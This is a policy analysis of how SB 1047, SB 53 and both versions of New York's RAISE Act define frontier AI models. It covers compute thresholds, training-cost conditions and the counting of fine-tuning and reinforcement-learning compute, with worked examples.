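# How California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act Define a Frontier AI Model

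## The three bills and how training compute is measured

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are state bills on frontier AI models, the largest and most capable general-purpose models of their time. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed one version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement in March 2026. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two versions define a frontier model differently, so this report calls them the "2025 RAISE text" and the "2026 RAISE text".

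All four texts first test whether training the model took more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The total number of operations is the model's training compute. This measure appeals to legislators partly because it is practical. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, point out that a developer can estimate the number before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model can do.

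### Counting operations

An operation is one elementary calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Both California bills and the 2026 RAISE text count "integer or floating-point operations", and the 2025 RAISE text gives these two types as examples. Integer operations use whole numbers, while floating-point operations can also handle numbers with a fractional part. AI training relies mostly on floating-point operations (FLOP), so researchers measure training compute in FLOP.

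Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the number performed per second. SB 1047 also used the per-second measure, in a separate provision on data centers that defined a "computing cluster" as networked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. The smallest such cluster, running at that maximum, would need a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

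For language models there is a simple way to estimate the total. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*ScAn-Bench* (2026) breaks the factor of six into two parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a token by multiplying by each parameter and adding the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the training program works out how each parameter contributed to the error and how to change it, which takes about twice as many operations and accounts for the other four.

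Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 29 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.9 × 10^13) = 6.96 × 10^25 operations. This is about 30% below the 10^26 threshold. A model of that size would reach the threshold with nearly 42 trillion training tokens.

The formula counts only the parameters used to process each token. In the worked case that means all 400 billion, but many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. The open-source model Trinity Large also has 400 billion parameters, but only 13 billion are active for any one token. *ÜberWeb* (2026) estimates that training it on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^24 operations, about a fiftieth of the worked case. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would overstate Trinity Large's training compute thirtyfold. A model's total parameter count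 is therefore a poor guide to whether it is near the compute threshold.

The formula also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts a model reads. This makes little difference in ordinary training. Erben and colleagues checked the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose 405 billion parameters are all active. It gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. They caution that training mainly on very long texts, of 100,000 tokens or more, would require a more detailed formula.

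A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. That share is usually between 20% and 60% for language models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of close to 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of peak, that many chips would take roughly 177 days to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, which the company xAI had by July 2024, would take about 29 days.

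According to Erben and colleagues, the two methods typically agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when the estimator has to guess some of the inputs. A factor of two could decide whether the law applies to the worked case at 7 × 10^25 operations, though it would not matter for a model at 10^24. None of the four texts prescribes a method. By contrast, the EU's AI Act has its own threshold at 10^25, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method and count every floating-point operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

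### The stages of training

Developers usually train a model in several stages. In pre-training, which comes first, the model learns to predict text from a very large, general body of data. This stage has historically used most of the computing operations. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on additional data, often a much smaller set chosen for a particular purpose. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters towards higher scores. Knowledge distillation uses a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller model to have similar capabilities.

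The same formula applies to fine-tuning, provided the developer counts the tokens again each time the model goes through the data. Reinforcement learning requires a longer calculation because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. Generating them requires only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for the learning step, according to *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026). *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also counts a forward pass by a reference model that evaluates the same attempts, for a total of about 10. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a trillion tokens of attempts would then add 4 × 10^24 operations. If the developer discards most attempts, and the model needs ten tries to produce one correct answer worth keeping, generation takes ten times as much compute per answer kept.

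Engineers can estimate the compute used in each stage of training, but the law decides which stages count toward the total. The 10^26 figure appeared in 2023 in Executive Order 14110, a federal order on AI. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) observes that the order left open whether fine-tuning counted. The EU's AI Act counts it. SB 53 and the 2026 RAISE text use a cumulative count, which adds the operations of later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to those of the original run.

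### From SB 1047 to the 2026 RAISE text

California state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed the Senate on 21 May 2024 and the Assembly on 28 August, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size instead of the risks of their use.

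He then convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, aimed to put the group's recommendations into law. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The Senate gave final approval on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

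In New York, Hochul signed the 2025 RAISE text, bill S6953-B, on 19 December 2025. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed on the condition that lawmakers agree to amend the act in the new year. The amendment, bill S8828, replaced the whole article with a new one whose definitions follow SB 53 almost word for word. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026.

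The 2025 RAISE text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, 19 March 2026. It therefore appears to have been in force for about a week before the replacement moved the start to 1 January 2027.

Published summaries do not reliably distinguish the original RAISE Act from the amended version. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum presents the amended provisions as part of what Hochul signed on 19 December, but they did not become law until March. Cooley gets the sequence right but wrongly says that the original act, S6953-B, includes an annual independent audit and a section protecting employees who report safety concerns.

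### What being covered entails

SB 1047, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have imposed duties on developers of "covered models", its term for models in scope. Before the initial training run, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If the risk of such harm was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation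 caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation.

The 2025 RAISE text dropped the duties that applied before training but kept much of the rest. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a large developer to publish a safety protocol before deploying a frontier model, keep test results detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also barred the developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or causing damage of $1 billion or more. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

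SB 53 relies on publication and reporting and has no such ban, as its full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, including details such as intended uses and restrictions. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and they may not retaliate against safety staff who disclose serious dangers. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments. Only these large developers are liable for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation.

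The 2026 RAISE text adopts most of these duties but not the protection for staff. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shortens the ordinary deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. It also requires large frontier developers to share the cost of running the scheme and to file a disclosure statement, which lists their principal owners, with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Like SB 53, it lets a developer release a model it has judged dangerous if the developer makes the required disclosures and follows its own published framework.

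### The four definitions side by side

The table gives each text's definition as enacted or, for SB 1047, as passed by the legislature.

| Element | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) | 2025 RAISE text (replaced) | 2026 RAISE text (effective 2027) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | More than 10^26; a state agency could reset the figure from 2027 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
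| Cost | Compute cost above $100 million, at average cloud market prices when training starts | None | Compute cost of the final training run above $100 million, at average published US cloud prices when training starts | None |
| Kind of model | Any AI model | Foundation model: trained on broad data, designed for general output, adaptable to many tasks | Any AI model | Foundation model, as in SB 53 |
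| Later modifications | Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, creates a new covered model | Cumulative count: operations for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications add to the original run | No provision | Cumulative count, as in SB 53 |
| Distillation | No specific provision | No specific provision | Includes a model distilled from a frontier model, if its compute cost exceeds $5 million | No specific provision |
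| Developer test | Performs the initial training of a covered model, or fine-tunes one above the amounts given under later modifications | Frontier developer: has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used or intends to use the required compute. Large frontier developer: also had, with affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year | Large developer: has trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total compute costs on training frontier models; exempts accredited colleges and universities for academic research | Same two tiers as SB 53; exempts accredited New York colleges and universities for academic research, and the Empire AI research consortium |

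## How large and how costly a training run must be

### The number of operations

SB 1047, SB 53 and the 2026 RAISE text define the minimum in the same words, as a quantity of computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Executive Order 14110, which used the same number, is no longer in force, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes.

SB 1047's threshold is a total number of operations for a training run, but the newsletter Tech Brew (2024) mistakenly reported it as 10^26 operations per second, a speed that would require about a hundred billion H100 chips.

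The phrase covers both kinds of arithmetic, so a developer cannot get under the threshold by training with whole numbers. It does not specify precision, the number of binary digits (bits) the computer uses for each number. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers and sometimes with 8-bit numbers, which are less exact but which an H100 can process about twice as fast. On the plain wording, every operation counts once whatever its precision, as the European Commission's guidelines expressly provide for the EU threshold. A run of 1.5 × 10^26 8-bit operations would therefore exceed the 10^26 threshold. Counting two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation would reduce the total to 7.5 × 10^25, which is under the threshold, but nothing in the texts supports that conversion.

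The standard formula counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, but chips usually perform both in one instruction. None of the texts specifies whether to count the pair as one operation or two. Counting it as one would halve the total, which could matter for a model near the threshold.

Developers also often save memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. A run that the formula puts at 8 × 10^25 operations would then take about 1.07 × 10^26. On a literal reading, the model is over the threshold, but a developer relying on the formula would conclude that it is not.

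The 2025 RAISE text was looser because it gave integer and floating-point operations only as examples. It could also have covered the single-bit logical operations that some experimental networks use instead of multiplication.

Wiener (2024) defended the 10^26 threshold in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, an open letter of 1 July to the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He called it a clear way to exclude models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. He wrote that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 operations and that existing models had already undergone tests for highly hazardous capabilities.

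The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was less sure that the figure would last. In its analysis of 18 June 2024, it estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that amount. The committee thought that better data and designs might one day make a 10^25 model dangerous, or that a 10^26 model might prove harmless. It added that in five years it might make no sense to test 10^26 models rigorously when others had used 10^27 or 10^29. It therefore proposed letting a state agency reset the number from 2027. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected in August that the bill put no guardrails on this power. That was an overstatement, since the committee's amendments tied any new figure to scientific evidence, accepted national and international standards, and the models posing the greatest risk.

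### The kind of model

SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE text applied to AI models of any kind. SB 1047, as archived by AGORA, defined AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. That definition includes models that steer cars as well as models that write essays.

Y Combinator, the startup accelerator, argued that courts could stretch SB 1047 to cover Google's search algorithm or a social network's recommendation algorithm. Wiener replied that the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million ruled this out. His answer depended on the size of such software, not its purpose, so a recommendation algorithm that was large and costly enough would have been a covered model.

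SB 53 and the 2026 RAISE text (New York State Senate, 2026) also require the model to be a foundation model, meaning that it is trained on broad data, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Neither text defines "broad", "generality" or "wide range".

A driving model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations on video from millions of cars would not be a foundation model if its developer designed it to produce only steering, braking and acceleration commands, because its output would not be general. Whether its data set is broad is debatable, since the video might show every kind of road and weather but would all show driving. SB 53 and the 2026 RAISE text would not apply to the model, however many operations its training took. SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE text would have covered it if the run also cost more than $100 million.

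A biology model is harder to classify. Suppose a developer spends the same number of operations on DNA and protein sequences from across the tree of life, and researchers can adapt the resulting model to predict the effects of mutations, design enzymes or compare genomes. The data are broad and the tasks varied by the standards of biology, but compared with a chatbot, the model has one subject and one type of output. The texts don't specify which comparison to make. The choice matters more here than in the driving case because the 2026 RAISE text counts expert-level assistance in creating a biological weapon among its catastrophic risks. A strict reading of "foundation model" could therefore exclude a model with one of the capabilities that concerned the legislature.

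A developer probably cannot avoid the definition by selling a general model for a single purpose. A model trained on much of the public internet and sold only as a programming assistant can still write about almost anything and adapt to many tasks. Its developer's best argument would be based on the word "designed", which makes the developer's intention relevant. Internal documents describing a general-purpose training run would weaken that argument.

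### What 10^26 operations cost

SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE text also required the training compute to cost more than $100 million at cloud market prices. Cloud companies rent out AI chips, known as GPUs, by the hour, so the cost follows from the number of chip-hours:

compute cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, meaning it achieves 40% of that peak, it performs about 396 trillion per second, so 10^26 operations take about 2.5 × 10^11 GPU-seconds, or 70 million GPU-hours. That costs about $140 million at $2 per GPU-hour and $100 million at about $1.42. At any lower price, a run just over 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million, so the cost condition excludes it.

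The table repeats the calculation for other levels of utilization, for 8-bit numbers and for Nvidia's newer B200 chip, which can perform up to about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

| Chip, precision and utilization | GPU-hours for 10^26 operations | Cost at $2 an hour | Hourly price at which the run costs $100 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100, 16-bit, 20% | 140 million | $281 million | $0.71 |
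| H100, 16-bit, 40% | 70 million | $140 million | $1.42 |
| H100, 16-bit, 60% | 47 million | $94 million | $2.14 |
| H100, 8-bit, 40% | 35 million | $70 million | $2.85 |
| B200, 16-bit, 40% | 31 million | $62 million | $3.24 |

Two developers could thus perform the same number of operations on the same type of chip, at the same hourly price, and end up on different sides of the $100 million line because one used its chips more efficiently. Lower precision similarly cuts the hours needed to perform the same number of operations.

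Estimates from 2024 fell on both sides of the $100 million threshold. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz cited rough calculations by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, the generation of Nvidia chips before the H100. The lower figure matches the table's 8-bit case at $2 an hour, though other assumptions could also produce it. Clark expected the next generation of chips to reduce the cost much further.

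The effect of a cost condition today would depend on the chip as much as on the rental price. For a 16-bit run of 10^26 operations at 40% utilization, the condition would exclude a developer using H100s only if the average rental price were below $1.42 per chip-hour, and one using B200s only if it were below $3.24. B200s rent for more per hour than H100s but need less than half as many hours, so the condition is more likely to exclude a run on B200s unless their hourly price is more than about 2.3 times that of H100s.

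The cost condition would hardly matter for much larger runs. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations on B200s would cost less than $100 million only if each chip rented for less than about $0.65 an hour. A cost condition could realistically exclude only models trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations, which are more likely to come from developers following the leaders than from the leaders.

### How California and New York priced a run

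Both cost conditions covered only computing, not wages or data, and were based on market prices instead of the developer's actual spending. A company with its own data centers therefore could not use its lower internal costs. The conditions used prices from the start of training, so a developer could work out in advance whether a planned run would exceed $100 million. Both texts let the developer make the estimate, as long as it was reasonable.

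That left some choice about which price to use for runs near the cost threshold. Cloud prices vary by provider, chip type and contract length. SB 1047 referred only to "average market prices of cloud compute" and did not specify whether a developer training on B200s should use the average for B200s or for all AI chips, or whether discounts for large customers counted. The New York State Senate's 2025 RAISE text was a little more precise because it required average published prices in the United States. Published prices generally omit privately negotiated discounts, so New York's rule would tend to give a higher cost for the same run and cover slightly more models.

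New York's other difference had the opposite effect. Its 2025 text counted only the cost of compute used in the "final training run", a term it did not define. Suppose a developer stops pre-training after 8 × 10^25 operations, then resumes from the saved parameters and performs another 4 × 10^25. On H100s at 40% utilization and $2 an hour, all of this training costs about $169 million. If only the resumed part is the final training run, the cost counted under New York's text is $56 million, and the model is not covered even though its training took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A developer could have split its training on purpose to avoid coverage. Perhaps the more natural reading is that "final" distinguishes the training of the released model from earlier experiments, in which case both parts count. SB 1047 had no such phrase and counted the cost of all the training compute.

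SB 1047 also adjusted its $100 million threshold for inflation each year from 2026, using California's consumer price index. New York's 2025 text did not adjust for inflation. A 3% increase in the threshold would have raised the break-even price in the worked example only from $1.42 to $1.47, which is small compared with the differences between chips.

The next table applies the base tests of all four texts to some imaginary training runs, each on H100s at 40% utilization.

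| Training run | SB 1047 | SB 53 | 2025 RAISE text | 2026 RAISE text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose model, 1.2 × 10^26 operations at $2 an hour ($169 million) | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| The same model at $1.10 an hour ($93 million) | Outside | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| General-purpose model, 8 × 10^25 operations at $2 an hour ($112 million) | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
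| Driving model, 2 × 10^26 operations at $2 an hour ($281 million) | Inside | Outside | Inside | Outside |

SB 1047 let the state agency change the number of operations but not the $100 million minimum cost. In its June 2024 analysis, the Assembly committee acknowledged that the legislature might have to step in if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved dangerous. The fixed amount also limited the effect of lowering the operations threshold. On the worked example's assumptions, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the agency had set the threshold at 10^25 to match the EU, models trained with between 10^25 and 7 × 10^25 operations would still have been outside the bill.

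### From equivalent capability to a cost condition

SB 1047 initially defined covered models by compute or capability, with no cost condition. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March draft, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or reasonably expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. The capability alternative widened the bill's scope.

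The alternative test in the draft of 16 April 2024 covered a model trained with enough compute to create a reasonable expectation of "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Because the year was fixed, the bill would have covered smaller and smaller runs as researchers found ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. If the number of operations needed halved every year, for example, a run of 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 2026 would have been enough.

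The clause would have been difficult to apply because it required developers to predict how well a model trained with a given amount of compute would perform. By Wiener's account, no publicly released model had used 10^26 operations as of July 2024, so developers would have had to extrapolate from smaller models to the scores that a 10^26-operation model might have achieved.

Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) criticized the equivalence clause in a letter of 8 May, SIIA's *SB 1047 Sen. Approps. Coalition Oppose* (2024). They complained that it gave developers little or no certainty and that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year. The complaint about certainty was fair, but obsolescence was a better objection to the fixed number of operations than to the equivalence clause, which would have kept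 up with improvements in training methods.

The early drafts balanced their wide definition with a "limited duty exemption". A developer could claim it before training by showing that the planned model would score lower than a comparison model on every relevant benchmark and have no greater general capability. The comparison model had to be either another exempt model or one outside the bill that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities. The equivalence clause could therefore cover many models without subjecting all of them to the full duties.

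Wiener announced the amendment to SB 1047 at a town hall event, saying, "We're not looking to cover startups," according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. The amendment, dated 5 June 2024 in the bill's version history, deleted the equivalence clause and required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost to be covered. The cost was at first based on prices "at the time of training", but the Assembly committee's version two weeks later used prices at the start of training.

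The government-relations firm MultiState wrote in *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* that critics had worried that many models would soon pass 10^26 operations, and that the equivalence clause would over time catch smaller models of similar general capability. Both changes were meant to spare smaller developers. Wiener told Y Combinator that the $100 million requirement came from his commitment to keeping startups out of the bill. The sponsors' page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, had presented a cost above $100 million as a consequence of training on this scale. The amendment made it a separate condition, which a model could fail to meet if prices fell.

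This was the main objection of Mowshowitz, who supported regulation of frontier models. He wrote that the operations requirement was effectively irrelevant, because 10^26 operations would probably cost less than $100 million before the end of 2024. A bill that had become stricter over time would now become weaker. He still expected the practical loss to be small, because the leading developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model, and a developer spending less could probably have used the exemption under the old draft. The second reason soon stopped applying, because the Assembly committee removed the exemption later in June.

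Opponents of the bill disliked the new condition for other reasons. A coalition letter of June 2024 is available as both R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* and International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024). Its signatories argued that the cost of a training run is not always easy to state, that the regulator would have an incentive to investigate companies' finances, and that a competitor could train a similar model six months later without any regulation. Using market prices answers much of the first two objections, because a regulator would need to know the GPU-hours and the rental price but not what the company had paid. The point about timing is correct. In the worked example, a run of 10^26 operations costs $112 million at $1.60 an hour and $98 million at $1.40, so a price drop of an eighth could give two identical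 models different legal treatment.

Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because, it said, even early-stage AI startups routinely had higher training costs. It cited the many startups, including several it had funded, that had raised well over $100 million from investors to pay for training. But the threshold applied to the cost of compute for a single model, not to a company's total funding or its spending on data. The firm was right that startups were not exempt as such, since a small company that spent $100 million on compute for one model would have had the same duties as Google.

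The firm also predicted that advances in computing would soon bring many startups under SB 1047. It compared the bill to 1990s export controls on supercomputers, whose limits a modern smartphone would exceed. This argument holds only against a threshold based on operations alone, and SB 1047 also had a cost condition. Cheaper computing would let more developers reach 10^26 operations, but it would also push the cost of doing so below $100 million, so the bill would not cover them.

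SB 53 has no cost condition, and New York dropped its own when it adopted California's definition, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports. A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is now a frontier model whether the compute cost $20 million or $200 million. Both states still reserve the heavier duties for developers with high revenue.

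Neither law restored the equivalence clause, so neither covers a model that matches a frontier model but took fewer operations to train. California's legislature was aware of this gap and declared in the findings of SB 53, archived by AGORA, that foundation models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that additional legislation may be needed then.

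## Counting fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other modifications

SB 53 and the 2026 RAISE text count training operations cumulatively, so training that a developer does long after the original run, even after release, can take a model past 10^26 operations. The count is simplest when one developer does all of the training.

### The cumulative clause

SB 53 requires the computing total to include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". The rule is in section 22757.11(i)(2) of California's Business and Professions Code, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces.

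SB 53 does not define the "original training run". For a language model it most naturally means pre-training. Some developers add a stage called mid-training, in which the pre-trained model is trained on a smaller and better selection of data. The clause counts mid-training whether it belongs to the original run or modifies its result. The phrase matters more for failed runs and experiments, which use a lot of compute, and it is unsettled whether those count. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024.

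Because SB 53 counts "any" "subsequent" fine-tuning, it sets no deadline or minimum size for the fine-tuning it includes. Under SB 1047, fine-tuning created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Under SB 53, even a fine-tuning run of 10^20 operations is added to the total, although it would take a million such runs to reach the threshold of 10^26 by themselves.

"Material" is harder to interpret. It may qualify only the "other" modifications, so that all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count. Or the word "other" may imply that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count only when they are material. Trivial fine-tuning adds trivial compute, so the difference between these readings would matter mainly if a developer divided a large job into many small ones and called each of them immaterial. That argument is weak because of the word "any".

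Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering things of the same kind as the examples before it. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the examples here, both change a model's parameters through further training. Training a text model to handle images would fit. Connecting a model to a search engine would fit less well, but it would add nothing to the compute count because it involves no training.

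The preceding model must be a foundation model but need not be a frontier model, so later training can bring a model over the threshold even if pre-training did not. The law firm Cooley reads New York's version the same way. A developer might instead start from a narrow model, such as a driving model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, and make it general with another 5 × 10^25. The words about modifications would not strictly apply, because the preceding model was not a foundation model. The total would probably still count, because the basic definition depends on how much computing power the finished model "was trained using", and the word "include" suggests that the list is not complete.

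The 2026 RAISE text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats the clause word for word, as does the codified law in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*. SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE text had no such clause. Gluck noted this difference between SB 53 and the New York bill while the bill was awaiting the governor's signature.

### One model under the four texts

Suppose a developer pre-trains a general-purpose model with 7 × 10^25 operations, fine-tunes it with 10^25 and then uses 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

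This model is a frontier model under SB 53 and the 2026 RAISE text. It is a foundation model, and because the clause adds together the compute from all three stages, it passes the threshold two thirds of the way through reinforcement learning. Neither law has a cost condition.

The other two texts also require a cost above $100 million. The table prices each stage on H100 chips at $2 an hour, with pre-training and fine-tuning at 40% utilization. Reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently because the model spends much of the time generating text. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilization for it in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The last column uses 10%, which falls within both ranges.

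| Stage | Operations | Cost with reinforcement learning at 40% utilization | Cost with reinforcement learning at 10% utilization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 7 × 10^25 | $98 million | $98 million |
| Fine-tuning | 10^25 | $14 million | $14 million |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^25 | $42 million | $169 million |
| Total | 1.1 × 10^26 | $154 million | $281 million |

Coverage under SB 1047 is doubtful. The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, but as the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains, it applied only to a model that was already covered, and a base model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations was not. The bill's final text also defined a developer as someone who performs the "initial training" of a covered model, and it imposed several duties before that training began. These provisions suggest that the legislature meant the 10^26 threshold to apply only to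 the first training run. On that reading, the model meets neither the compute threshold nor the cost threshold, since pre-training took fewer than 10^26 operations and cost slightly less than $100 million.

There is a respectable counterargument that all three stages counted toward the compute threshold. The main definition required only that the model be "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and the finished model was. The bill defined fine-tuning as further training of a model that was already covered, so further training of an uncovered model was not "fine-tuning" in the bill's sense and could count as ordinary training. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* took a similar view of the cost condition, describing the $100 million as "including your fine-tuning costs". The argument is strongest if the developer planned all three stages from the start, because it could then have carried out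 the early duties on time.

Under the 2025 RAISE text, the cost condition is harder to apply than the operation count. The text had no separate rule for fine-tuning, so little in it prevents a reader from adding together the operations from all three stages. But the New York State Senate limited the cost condition to compute used in the "final training run". If that phrase means all three stages, the model is covered. If it means only pre-training, the cost is $98 million and the model is not covered. If it means only the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model is covered at 10% chip utilization but not at 40%, because lower utilization raises the cost of the same computation.

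### How large reinforcement learning has become

The clause changes the result only when the original run falls short of 10^26 operations and later training makes up the difference. If later training takes *r* times as many operations as the original run, the total reaches the threshold when:

original run = 10^26 ÷ (1 + *r*)

Until recently *r* was very small. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, which covers all later stages. At that ratio the clause matters only for original runs between 9.9 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, a range so narrow that few models would fall into it.

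That changed around September 2024, when researchers found ways to make much larger amounts of reinforcement learning worthwhile. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer could match a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. Post-training spending would then rise from 1% to 10% of pre-training spending. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI took this route with GPT-5, which probably used less total training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

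Developers were also increasing the compute they used for post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that it could grow tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would reach 10% after four months and equal pre-training after eight. From then on, growth at that pace would require total training compute to grow almost as fast, so Epoch AI did not expect it to last much more than a year.

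The growth in reinforcement learning started from a low level, and outsiders know little about how far it has gone. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), reinforcement learning is still a small fraction of training cost for o1 and o3, OpenAI's early reasoning models, and there is little public data on scaling it. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026) reported that recent capability gains had come largely from more reinforcement learning and that the laboratories were concentrating on it.

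The coding company Cursor has published a much higher figure for its model Composer 2.5, which it built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the model's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning, or about 5.7 times the compute used for the base model.

| Later training compared with the original run | Original run at which the total reaches 10^26 |
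| --- | --- |
| 1% (typical before late 2024) | 9.9 × 10^25 |
| 10% (Epoch AI's example) | 9.1 × 10^25 |
| 57% (the model in the worked example) | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| 100% | 5 × 10^25 |
| 5.7 times (Composer 2.5) | 1.5 × 10^25 |

Composer 2.5 is probably an extreme case. Cursor specialized in coding and started from a base model that another company had paid to train, so it could put its whole budget into later stages. The 85% also includes continued pre-training, and Cursor does not say whether it measured operations or money. If it measured money, and the later training achieved only a quarter of the chip utilization of the base model's training, the later training would account for about 59% of operations.

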